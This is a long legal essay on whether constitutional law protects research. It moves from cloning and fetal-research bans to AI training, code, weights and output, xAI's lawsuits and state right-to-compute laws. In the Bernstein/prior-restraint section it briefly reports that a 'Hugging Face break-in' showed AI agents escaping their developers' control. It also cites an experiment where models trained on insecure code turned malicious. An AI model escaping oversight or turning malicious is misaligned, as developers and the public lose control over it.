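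Casar's "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement is closer to what Marchant and Pope would allow, since it targets one danger and doesn't restrict the rest of AI. He would still have to specify how much help from AI is too much. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic had such a wide margin of error that a jury would have had to guess whether the company had broken a law against using AI to double the pace of research.

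## Whether the law protects a right to do experiments

Marchant and Pope set aside the constitutional question of whether there is a right to do research. Weinstein (2009) points out in *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science* that the Supreme Court has never squarely decided it. The US Constitution guarantees freedom of speech and religion by name, but it mentions science only in the clause on patents and copyrights. Someone who wants to overturn a research ban therefore has to argue that experiments fall under a right the courts already recognize, usually free speech. If experiments count as protected expression, a court will be suspicious of a ban from the start, but if they are ordinary conduct, like running a factory, a legislature can forbid them for almost any sensible reason.

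### How closely a court looks

American judges examine some laws much more closely than others, and the level of scrutiny often decides the case. Most laws get rational basis review, which they pass if they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Weinstein notes that courts applying this test almost never strike down a law. Strict scrutiny, the hardest test, applies when a law infringes a fundamental right or restricts speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

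Intermediate scrutiny falls between the two. The most relevant version here comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The Court accepted that burning the card might be partly speech, but said the government may still restrict such conduct if it has the constitutional power to do so, the restriction serves an important or substantial interest, that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, and the restriction limits expression no more than is essential to that interest. Later decisions relaxed the last condition, so the government now has to show only that it would achieve its aim less effectively without the restriction.

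The choice of test could decide whether a ban like the one in the House cloning bill of 2001 is upheld. According to the Congressional Research Service, a belief that personhood begins at conception and that cloning embryos is wrong would probably be enough to justify a ban on therapeutic cloning under rational basis review. The outcome would be less certain under strict scrutiny. A judge might ask, for instance, why Congress could not ban only the implantation of cloned embryos, as the Senate's alternative did.

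### A right rooted in tradition

When Congress debated cloning in 1997, Senator Tom Harkin said there were no "appropriate limits to human knowledge" and told his opponents to take their place beside the pope who tried to stop Galileo. Courts have been less receptive to this view. The Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of liberty without due process, and the Supreme Court reads this as protecting some fundamental rights the text does not list. But in *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), the Court said such a right must be deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition. It rejected a right to assisted suicide, noting that almost every state had long banned the practice.

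Advocates of a right to research cite the patent system as evidence of a tradition supporting that right. They also rely on *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), in which the Supreme Court said that liberty includes the freedom to "acquire useful knowledge". The Congressional Research Service doubts that *Meyer* helps them much, because the case concerned a law against teaching young children in foreign languages. Learning what other people already know differs from running an experiment. *Is There a Right to Clone?* (Andrews 1998) makes a similar distinction. In 1969 a federal court suggested that obscenity laws could not stop the Kinsey Institute from studying obscene materials, but other courts have refused to recognize a fundamental right to experiment.

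People who want to clone a child have a somewhat better claim because of the Court's cases on contraception and procreation. They can also point out that no state has banned in vitro fertilization, which suggests that the country tolerates new ways of having children. Their claim depends largely on whether a court would count cloning as reproduction. Cass Sunstein, a constitutional scholar, wrote in 2002 that the case was simple if the right had to come from tradition: "There is no such right." The Congressional Research Service, citing his essay, expected the danger to cloned children to be enough to justify a ban on reproductive cloning if no fundamental right was involved.

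### Experiments as speech, or a step toward it

The free-speech argument became popular during the 1970s dispute over recombinant DNA. John Robertson, a law professor, argued that if the Constitution protects publishing a result, it must also protect the steps needed to produce it. He compared scientists to reporters. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court had said that without some protection for gathering news, "freedom of the press could be eviscerated".

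Robertson argued that scientists have a strong right to choose what to investigate and a weaker right to choose how, which ends where an experiment would cause direct, substantial harm to others. He doubted that the Supreme Court would recognize research as a fundamental right under the due process clause, so he relied mostly on the First Amendment.

Natalie Ram, a law professor who thinks the First Amendment does limit research bans, rejects this argument for that conclusion. In *Science as Speech* (2017), she points out that the Court in *Branzburg* would not let reporters withhold their sources' names from grand juries. The Court had already let the government refuse to approve a man's passport for a trip to Cuba, even though he wanted to gather information there. A reporter who steals documents or taps a telephone can still go to prison, however newsworthy the result.

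Her other objection is that Robertson's argument has no clear limit, because almost anything can lead to speech. If the law protected every necessary step toward publication, people could claim a constitutional right to bake a cake because they planned to write about it online. Robertson tried to avoid this by saying that science, like the press, produces knowledge especially useful for public and private decisions. But judges would then have to rank kinds of speech by their worth, which the First Amendment mostly forbids.

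Other writers argue that an experiment is a form of expression, like burning a flag. The Supreme Court has protected conduct as expression when someone intends to convey a particular message and the people watching are likely to understand it. Laboratory work fits this test poorly, because a scientist performing an experiment is trying to find something out and often, as Ram points out, nobody is watching. The scientist may explain the experiment later, but then the explanation is the speech. In 2006 the Court rejected a similar claim from law schools that had restricted military recruiters, because nobody could tell what the restriction meant until the schools explained it.

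Some experiments convey a message directly, as when a security researcher breaks into a voting machine on stage to show the audience that it can be hacked. But a theory that protected only experiments performed for an audience would leave out most of science.

### Why the state objects

Ram's own theory depends on the government's purpose. Suppose a legislature fears that research on gun violence will discredit a gun law it has just passed. It cannot legally forbid people to discuss the findings. But if it could ban the research, it could prevent the same discussion by preventing the findings. Ram concludes that the First Amendment must limit the government's power to prevent knowledge as well as its power to censor it.

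She would modify the Supreme Court's *O'Brien* test to ask whether the government's interest was unrelated to suppressing the production of knowledge, rather than expression. A ban meant to keep people from finding something out would be presumptively invalid, while a rule meant to prevent harm during the research would be presumptively valid, even if it made some research impossible. Bill Joy's proposal to avoid danger by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge would be presumptively invalid on its face.

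**Germline editing.** In 2015 researchers in China reported that they had edited a gene in human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Other scientists called for a halt to all such experiments, mainly for fear that someone would use the technique to produce children. Ram accepts that preventing unsafe clinical use is an important goal, but argues that the state could achieve it by banning clinical use. A ban on laboratory work would reduce the danger only by keeping scientists from learning how to edit embryos well, so it would fail her test. She also sees no obvious limit to the argument for a ban, since knowledge gained from editing mice or bacteria might also help someone edit a child.

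Whether the law protects cloning for medical research depends on the reason for banning it. Representative Weldon told the House that if laboratories made cloned embryos, an unscrupulous doctor could easily implant one. Ram thinks courts would strike down a ban made for that reason, because it aims to stop people from learning how to clone. But courts would probably uphold a ban meant to protect the women who supply the eggs.

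According to one estimate in the House debate, treating 16 million Parkinson's patients would take at least 800 million eggs from 80 million women. Each woman would take drugs for about a month and then undergo surgery. Roughly 1% of such cycles cause a severe and potentially fatal reaction, so one cycle per woman would cause about 800,000 severe reactions. The South Korean researcher Woo Suk Hwang, who falsely claimed to have derived stem cells from cloned embryos, used more than 2,000 eggs from 129 women, including at least one junior member of his team. Ram concedes that a rule requiring free and informed consent would interfere with much less research than a ban would. But because the government's purpose is legitimate, she would not require it to choose the least restrictive rule.

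**Infectious disease.** A ban on making flu viruses more contagious would probably fail if the government's reason was that terrorists might use the results. National security is as important as any interest can be, but this ban would serve it by preventing a discovery. It might not even do that, since one of the two teams that made bird flu more contagious around 2011 worked in the Netherlands. A rule that such work take place only in high-containment laboratories would pass. (The government's 2014 pause on some virus research raised no such question, because it only withheld federal money and asked other scientists to stop voluntarily.)

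Ram allows two exceptions. If the danger is so great that the government could lawfully block publication, it could also block the experiment. A ban might also survive if the knowledge could be used only for harm. She thinks such cases are rare, but mentions one candidate from the government's biosecurity advisers: putting a virulence gene from an unrelated organism into a virus that spreads through the air.

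Ram's test fits the harm principle fairly well when the danger comes from the experiment itself. If a legislature banned a flu experiment because the virus might escape, the ban would be presumptively valid because it would prevent harm from the research rather than from the knowledge it produced. The same ban would be presumptively invalid if the stated fear was misuse of the knowledge. This distinction would not matter much to the people who might die in the pandemic. A legislature worried about both dangers could also mention only the one that courts accept. Ram admits that a law's purpose is often hard to identify, but answers that judges have to identify it in other areas of constitutional law.

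She also does not test the objection that mattered most to many supporters of the House cloning bill, that the research destroys embryos. People with that objection do not mind scientists learning about early human development some other way. Since their purpose is unrelated to suppressing knowledge, a court would have to decide only whether protecting an embryo in a dish is an important enough interest. In discussing gene editing, Ram suggests that the state's interest in developing life may be stronger in a laboratory than in a pregnancy, because no woman's freedom over her own body weighs against it. By that reasoning, the House bill would probably pass the modern test most sympathetic to scientific freedom, provided Congress defended it on moral grounds.

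### Who should draw the line

McDonald (2005), in *Government Regulation or Other "Abridgements" of Scientific Research*, examined the Constitution's text and history, Supreme Court precedents and American political traditions, and found no First Amendment right to research as such. He thinks Americans have respected free inquiry for much of the past century, but not long or deeply enough for courts to create a special right. The First Amendment does protect the parts of research that involve communication. A scientist may receive information from someone willing to give it, record her observations and publish her conclusions, and courts would closely scrutinize a law aimed at any of these. A law aimed at the experiment itself might get the same scrutiny if it also burdened expression, but not otherwise.

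Keane, in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*, also argues for limited protection. He complains that many commentators take it as obvious that the First Amendment protects cloning, stem cell research and even bioweapons research, although no court has directly addressed the issue. He uses California to show what is at stake. In 2004 its voters wrote a right to conduct stem cell research into the state constitution and set aside $3 billion to pay for it. But federal law overrides state constitutions, so if Congress made the research a crime, a California scientist would need a right under the US Constitution.

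Weinstein objects on democratic grounds. He thinks judges should overrule a legislature when a restriction on research truly threatens a fundamental individual right, but should leave questions of general social welfare to elected representatives. Weighing cloning's possible cures against its risks looks like a question of social welfare. But legislators sometimes have a stake in the outcome, as in Ram's example of research on gun violence. It is easier to trust them to compare risks and benefits than to decide whether anyone should study the effects of their own laws.

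Even a judge who adopted a stronger right might not use it to strike down a cloning ban. Weinstein discusses a 2005 article in which D. R. Irwin based a right to research on freedom of thought and said that courts should apply strict scrutiny. Irwin still concluded that the Supreme Court would uphold a ban on human cloning. Weinstein took this as a sign that Irwin's version of strict scrutiny was less strict than the name implies. He may be right, but Irwin's conclusion also suggests that the choice of theory may make little practical difference when judges already think a ban is reasonable.

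These scholars disagree much less about publication. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case on appeal because so much of the information was already public. In 2005 it only asked a scientific journal not to publish a model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply. The editors published the paper after concluding that a terrorist could find everything useful in it with a simple web search. So a scientist in the United States has much stronger legal protection when she publishes a dangerous finding than when she does the research that might produce it.

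### State bans on fetal research

Several states prohibited research on fetuses or embryos, and federal courts struck down some of the bans. None of these rulings rested on a right of researchers to do research, so the cases offer less support for scientific freedom than its advocates might expect.

In 1978 a federal court in Illinois held that medical researchers have no fundamental right to experiment, and in 1980 a court in Louisiana agreed. The Louisiana court said that a state could regulate experiments on the unborn as long as its rule was rational, given the "dangers of abuse inherent in any rapidly developing field". The Congressional Research Service observes that both courts rejected a fundamental right with little discussion. Both rulings applied the due process clause, so free-speech arguments for such a right remained largely untested.

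Louisiana then passed a new law banning experiments on an unborn child, or on one "born as the result of an abortion", unless the experiment was therapeutic for that child. In *Margaret S. v. Edwards* (1986), the Fifth Circuit struck down this ban solely because it was too vague. Due process requires that people be able to tell what a criminal law forbids. An expert witness had testified that every standard medical test began as an experiment and gradually became routine, with a wide range in between where it could be called either. The judges concluded that a doctor treating a pregnant woman could not tell what was illegal.

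One judge agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He pointed out that the parties had not argued that the word "experiment" was vague, and he thought its meaning was clear enough. He took the witness's complaint to be a policy argument that the ban would hold back medicine. He would have struck the ban down because Louisiana allowed research on human corpses and on tissue from miscarriages, but not on tissue from induced abortions, and had given no rational reason for the difference. So a research ban may occasionally fail even the least demanding legal test, even if scientists have no special right to do research.

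In 1990 Judge Ann Williams, in *Lifchez v. Hartigan*, struck down an Illinois law that made it a crime to experiment on a fetus produced by fertilization unless the experiment was therapeutic for the fetus. The fertility doctors who sued listed four meanings of "experiment", ranging from pure research to any treatment from which a doctor learns something useful for the next patient. The bill's sponsor had told the legislature that the word was quite clear, and quoted a dictionary that defined it as both a test of a known truth and a test of something untried.

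Williams's main example was amniocentesis, in which a doctor takes some of the fluid around a fetus to test for genetic disorders. Under most definitions it would have been an experiment shortly before 1975, when Illinois first passed its abortion law, but by 1985 the sponsor was assuring colleagues that his bill would not affect it. Williams wrote that a law is too vague if conduct can go from illegal to legal just because time passes. Taken literally, that is too broad, because a treatment that was good medicine in 1950 may be malpractice today, and nobody thinks malpractice law is void for that reason. Her point is stronger for criminal law, where a doctor could go to jail for adopting a technique a few years before everyone else did.

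Williams also held that the Illinois law violated women's right to privacy, because it would have prevented some patients from using donated embryos or new prenatal tests. She reasoned that if people have a right to contraception, they must also have a right to medical procedures that help them become pregnant. This right belonged to the patients, and the doctors benefited from it only indirectly. The right is also less secure now, because Williams relied partly on *Roe v. Wade*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, although the contraception cases she cited still stand.

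According to Andrews, an appeals court affirmed *Lifchez*, and another struck down Utah's ban for vagueness in 1995. Arizona's ban was struck down for the same reason in 2000. The most successful constitutional objection to these bans has therefore been vagueness, which is closer to Marchant and Pope's complaint about drafting than to the expansive liberty argument. A legislature can answer this objection by writing a clearer law. The rule against vagueness applies to any criminal statute, so a company prosecuted over the Sanders–Casar bill's list of "precursor" traits could also raise it.

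A clearer law can leave a loophole, however. Andrews found that most of the cloning bills of 1997 and 1998 were specific enough to avoid a vagueness challenge, but bills in five states covered only the creation of a "genetically identical" person. Those bills would arguably have banned nothing, because a clone gets a little of its DNA from the donated egg and so is never quite identical. California outlawed putting the nucleus of a human cell into a human egg, but three months later scientists in Wisconsin revealed that cow eggs could be used as well. Michigan responded by writing its law to cover both kinds of egg.

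### Where the law names scientific freedom

Other legal systems mention research explicitly, so nobody there has to show that an experiment is a kind of speech. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires the states that have joined to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". In its General Comment 25 of 2020, the UN committee that monitors the treaty interpreted this freedom to include researchers' ability to choose their aims and methods, which goes further than McDonald or Robertson would.

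The treaty lets a state limit that freedom by law to promote the general welfare, as long as the limit is proportionate and compatible with the nature of the right. The committee also endorsed precaution, meaning that states should act against unacceptable harm to people or the environment before the science is certain. It acknowledged that applying this to research itself is controversial, and said that precaution should not prevent scientific progress that benefits humanity. Both sides of the argument over superintelligence could reasonably quote the committee's document. An American scientist could make little use of it in court, because the United States signed the treaty in 1977 but has never ratified it.

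Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but Article 52 allows proportionate limits on all the rights in the charter, and Article 3 prohibits reproductive cloning. The charter binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they are carrying out EU law. Article 13's best-known use so far came in 2020, when the EU's Court of Justice relied on it when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven most of the Central European University out of Budapest. That case concerned a government's hostility to a university, which is much closer to what Michael Polanyi feared than a ban on a dangerous experiment would be.

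Germany has the strongest formal protection for research. Under Article 5(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law, art, science, research and teaching "shall be free". The Federal Constitutional Court defines science broadly, as any serious and systematic attempt to find the truth, which clearly includes experiments. The Basic Law lets ordinary legislation limit freedom of speech but has no such provision for research, so the legislature can restrict research only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as human life or dignity.

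Yet German law also allows prison sentences for some research that is legal in much of the United States. Under the Embryo Protection Act of 1990, a scientist who creates an embryo for any purpose other than pregnancy can receive up to three years in prison, and one who clones an embryo up to five. Supporters justify the act by the state's constitutional duty to protect life and dignity. The Federal Constitutional Court has held since 1975 that this duty extends to the unborn, but German lawyers still disagree about whether it covers an embryo in a dish, and the act is much harder to defend if it does not.

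The same court has allowed restrictions based on uncertain danger. In 2010 it upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including some that affected research. It reasoned that when the science is unsettled, the legislature may assess the risks for itself and need not wait for proof of harm. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence ask for something similar, and the court accepted this reasoning even though it strongly protects freedom of research.

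Britain has no single written constitution to guarantee scientific freedom, but it has licensed research on human embryos since the early 1990s, and in 2016 its regulator approved editing embryos' genes for research. A biologist who wants to do that work is better off in Britain than in Germany, even though Germany's constitution protects scientific freedom.

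## Whether the law protects writing code, training models and computing

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech, and no court has ruled on a ban on training AI models. A programmer seems to have an easier free-speech case against a research ban than a virologist does, because people write code in languages that other people can read, and much of what AI systems produce is text. The virologist would have to persuade a judge that an experiment, such as infecting a ferret, is a kind of speech.

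AI research also consists of several activities, and the law probably protects some much better than others. Someone may publish a paper on a new method, publish its source code, run that code on thousands of chips to train a model, release the model's weights, or use the model's output. A legislature could ban any one of these and leave the rest legal.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal risks for lawmakers who want to restrict dangerous AI. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will protect AI strongly, so that a lawsuit does not halt regulation already under way. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors such restrictions, so he has little motive to exaggerate the constitutional obstacles.

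### Publishing a paper

A ban on publishing AI research would restrict speech in the most ordinary sense, and the constitutional claim against it is very strong. Some people who fear superintelligence want the government to classify dangerous findings about AI, as it classifies research on nuclear weapons. Lawyers call information about how to design these weapons "born secret" because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret from the moment anyone works it out, even if that person has never had any connection to the government.

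Mark and Scher see the act as the obvious model for AI but warn that enforcing a similar rule would be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. The usual test, from a concurring opinion in that case, requires proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

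The 1979 order against *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb is the only ruling Mark and Scher found that directly addressed born secrets, and no appeals court ever reviewed it. The judge in that case also knew how destructive a hydrogen bomb is, but when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, nobody could point to comparable destruction by AI. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that AI agents can escape their developers' control, but it would not persuade many judges that publishing a particular training method will *surely* cause a disaster, because somebody with an enormous data center would have to use the method first.

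A secrecy law might still meet less resistance than this suggests. The leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so they would have little reason to sue if the law required it. The plaintiffs would more likely be academics and laboratories that publish openly, who also have the best claim to protection.

### Source code and the Bernstein case

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition at the time, and officials told him he needed a license to publish the program. He sued, arguing that the licensing rule was a prior restraint on academic speech. A federal district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states,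 upheld the decision 2–1. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that the licensing officials had almost unlimited discretion.

*Bernstein* is a weak precedent, though programmers often cite it as having settled that code is speech. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. The government then relaxed its export rules, and the rehearing never took place. The panel had also kept its ruling narrow, acknowledging that much software surely expresses nothing. Mark and Scher conclude that Snuffle won protection because Bernstein used it "in a speech-like manner", and that a court need not extend the same protection to all software.

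Two other appeals courts soon agreed that code can be speech, but this has not helped programmers much. In 2001 the Second Circuit heard a case about a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because Congress was concerned about what the program did when run. They upheld an order to take it down. Other courts have since rejected free-speech challenges to restrictions on exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors and on sharing code for 3D-printed guns.

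Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable languages such as Python and discuss with one another. Protection could depend on why the government objects. If Congress banned posting a training program because it feared people would run it, the DVD case would support the ban. If Congress feared that other researchers would learn from the program, the ban would be much like a ban on a paper. Most training code can be both run and learned from, so the two sides would argue over Congress's motive. A company that keeps its code private has a weaker claim than Bernstein had, because it isn't trying to communicate with anyone.

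### Running the computation

A ban on training restricts what people may do with their chips, and Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment does not cover hardware at all. *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, a 2023 opinion essay in Scientific American, gives arguments for and against a hypothetical cap on the size of AI models. Supporters could compare the cap to a noise ordinance. A city may limit the volume of outdoor concerts, even though music is expression, as long as it doesn't single out one genre. Opponents could reply that generative AI exists largely to produce prose, images and music, so a cap on computation would restrict a lot of expression.

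Older cases support each side. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because the state had singled out the press. Three years later it let New York close an adult bookstore where prostitution took place, even though this also stopped book sales, because the state was targeting the prostitution. A cap on training would look more like the bookstore case. It would single out AI, but AI models also steer cars and predict the shapes of proteins, and Congress would be targeting dangerous capabilities rather than the content of the models' output.

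The best reply is that training involves editorial choices. In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that a developer makes expressive decisions, as a newspaper editor does, when selecting training data, setting a model's aims and shaping its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies exercise editorial judgment when they choose and arrange the posts in their feeds.

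Barthold's argument is persuasive against a law that tells developers what their models must say about politics, but much weaker against a limit on how much computation they may use. A company under such a limit could still train its model on any texts and give it any opinions it liked. Similarly, a newspaper's freedom to print what it wants does not entitle it to run a press that might explode and destroy the neighborhood.

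A developer might also argue that the ban is aimed at knowledge of what larger models can do. This argument would probably fail under Natalie Ram's test, which depends on whether the state wants to prevent knowledge or harm. Congress would be trying to prevent the system from existing, and would presumably welcome a safer way to learn what it could do.

### Releasing the weights

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone a working copy that nobody can recall. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect this, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and the numbers are instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly, and read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code. That reading overstates the ruling, because the dispute was over source code and the panel didn't need to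 decide anything else.

Unreadability alone isn't enough to deny weights protection either. Nobody can read the grooves of a record, but the First Amendment protects the music on it. Mark and Scher's version of the unreadability argument would also become weaker if researchers learned to read weights more easily. A better reason to treat weights differently is that a model will do things nobody has chosen yet, whereas a record plays a performance somebody has already chosen.

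Mark and Scher argue for restricting release, and they think a licensing system could survive even if weights are speech. A license is a prior restraint, as is an order suppressing a particular article, but judges tolerate administrative schemes more readily. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that screened films, the Supreme Court required safeguards against censorship. As Mark and Scher summarize the law, officials need clear standards and must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal.

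That last safeguard is an obstacle for people who want to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Mark and Scher would require developers to prove safety before release, as drug companies do, but under the film cases the government would have to show the danger. The safeguards would not be needed if a court found the rules content-neutral, meaning that they do not depend on what the model communicates.

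A court might decide that mandatory safety tests regulate content. Safety tests of language models mostly consist of asking questions and judging the answers, and a test of whether a model will explain how to make a bioweapon is plainly about content. Changing a model to pass one test can also change what it says about other things. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations. A developer could argue that changing a model to pass a mandatory safety test might similarly alter the political views it expresses.

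If the rules depend on content, they must pass strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the rules could pass, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, a human rights group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organizations how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court let Congress forbid this, reasoning that even harmless help could free up resources for violence. It did not require evidence that either organization was about to attack the United States. Releasing a model that makes bioweapons easier to build seems comparable. Mark and Scher are less confident that the danger of losing control of AI would justify the rules, because they think some judges would find it too abstract.

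### Using what the model produces

A ban on using a model's output would restrict what people may read and write. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the output as the user's speech, even when it garbles what the user meant. They doubt that a model will have speech rights of its own, at least until courts see much better evidence that it means what it says.

Barthold argues that it doesn't matter who is speaking, because Americans have a right to *receive* information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it protected a man who kept obscene films at home. In 2017, it struck down a North Carolina law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Barthold asks how the government could come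 between a reader and a chatbot if it cannot come between a reader and foreign propaganda.

Barthold also anticipates the objection that people have a right to read only what is left after the government has regulated AI companies. In 1959 the Court refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it. A bookseller liable for every book would stock fewer, and his customers would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold thinks rules that make AI companies afraid to provide lawful material would likewise deprive their users of it.

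Some judges have questioned whether AI output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had been talking to a Character.ai chatbot. The company had sought dismissal on free-speech grounds, but the judge said it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled. Justice Barrett suggested in *Moody* that protection may require a human to have made some expressive choice about the result. Barthold considers such a requirement wrong and unworkable. His strongest reason is that *Lamont* rested on the reader's rights, and a reader can learn from a text regardless of who or what produced it.

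The argument about readers fits existing chatbots very well, but it is less useful against a ban on systems that nobody has built, because Lamont's magazine had already been printed and mailed. The Supreme Court has also let the government cut off a source of information for reasons unrelated to its content. In 2025 it upheld a law that would shut down TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court relied on Congress's aim of keeping the data of the app's roughly 170 million American users away from the Chinese government. Barthold thinks the decision embarrassed the Court, but it is still the law, and supporters of an AI ban would cite it.

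Some output has no reader, such as the commands an AI agent sends to a bank's computers. In 2000 the Second Circuit denied protection to a program's trading signals because customers were meant to follow them mechanically. By that reasoning, commands that a computer carries out automatically should have an even weaker claim to protection.

### Where xAI's lawsuits stand

Three suits that Elon Musk's company xAI has brought against state AI laws are the closest tests of these theories so far. None of the laws bans training or research.

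California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law exposes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that he treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers compare products, and applied a form of intermediate scrutiny. He thought it too early to say whether the law required more than necessary, and warned that xAI might still win. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a Ninth Circuit panel appeared skeptical of xAI's appeal on November 18. The panel had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal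 their training data?*).

The California case is relevant to any licensing system that requires public disclosures from developers. The Ninth Circuit has been fairly willing to let states demand facts, but it blocked another California law that required online companies to give opinions about whether their services could expose children to harmful material. By that reasoning, requiring developers to publish the amount of computation behind a model would be legally safer than requiring them to publish a judgment about whether it might escape control. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to show that the law is a serious burden.

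The most relevant claim comes from xAI's challenge to a 2024 Colorado law, which required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that helps decide such things as who gets a job or a loan. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), xAI complained in April 2026 that the law would force it to change the training and output of its chatbot, Grok, to suit the state's opinions. It cited *Moody* and its users' right to receive information. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

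No judge has ruled on that theory. The state and xAI agreed to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports that, under the agreement, xAI will request an injunction within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, and the attorney general will not enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for October 26, and enforcement was still suspended that month, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

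xAI's third suit is against an outright ban, though a small one. Minnesota forbids technology that makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, records that a judge refused on September 4 to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after its passage to sue. He did not discuss whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed.

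### Right-to-compute laws

Since the federal courts have not recognized a right to compute, its supporters have asked state legislatures to create one. Montana passed the first such law in April 2025. It requires restrictions on computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest in public health or safety. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, quotes this test with approval.

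This test is close to strict scrutiny, but stricter in one respect, because only health and safety can justify a restriction. California's disclosure law would probably fail in Montana, since helping customers choose between chatbots protects neither. A Montana ban on superintelligence might be upheld if the state had good evidence that it could kill people. So the act puts into law something like the presumption of liberty together with Mill's harm principle.

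Montana's act also regulates AI, even though the legislature wants to attract AI companies. When AI runs critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, companies must provide a way to shut the system down and return control to people within a reasonable time. They must also review its risks every year.

Other states had made less progress by about March 2026. Ohio's bill, introduced in 2025, had received four committee hearings. Nearly everyone who testified supported it, and the opponents mostly objected to data centers' water use. New Hampshire's HB 1124 had received one hearing, at which its sponsor let an AI tool testify. A separate group of New Hampshire legislators wanted to add the right to the state constitution. South Carolina's bill, which resembles Montana's, was in committee. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state lawmakers, was promoting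 a Right to Compute Act that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

New Hampshire's amendment would matter more than the ordinary bills. A legislature can repeal its own statutes or make exceptions to them, so an ordinary right-to-compute law mainly restrains state agencies and local governments. An amendment would also bind later legislatures, but it is much harder to pass because it needs approval from three-fifths of each chamber and then two-thirds of voters.

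Neither kind of law could stop a federal ban, because the US Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme over state law. California's constitutional right to do stem cell research could not have stopped one either. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid patients to grow marijuana at home for their own use, even though California allowed it, because home growing could affect the national market. Training a large model involves chips, money and customers from many states, so Congress's power over it is even clearer.

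A state whose law protects a right to compute could refuse to let its police help enforce a federal ban on AI, since Congress may not order them to. Such refusals have weakened federal marijuana law considerably, because federal agents cannot inspect every place where marijuana is grown. They would matter less for frontier AI, at least while training requires a data center that is hard to hide.

Federal supremacy can also limit states that want to restrict AI. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Even so, states had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by July 1, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

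### Which parts of a federal ban are exposed

The main question for the Sanders–Casar bill is therefore whether it violates the US Constitution. An act of Congress would at least avoid a dispute over whether an agency had the authority to impose a ban. Courts now require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to restrict frontier AI. A president who tried to impose a ban without Congress would probably lose in court.

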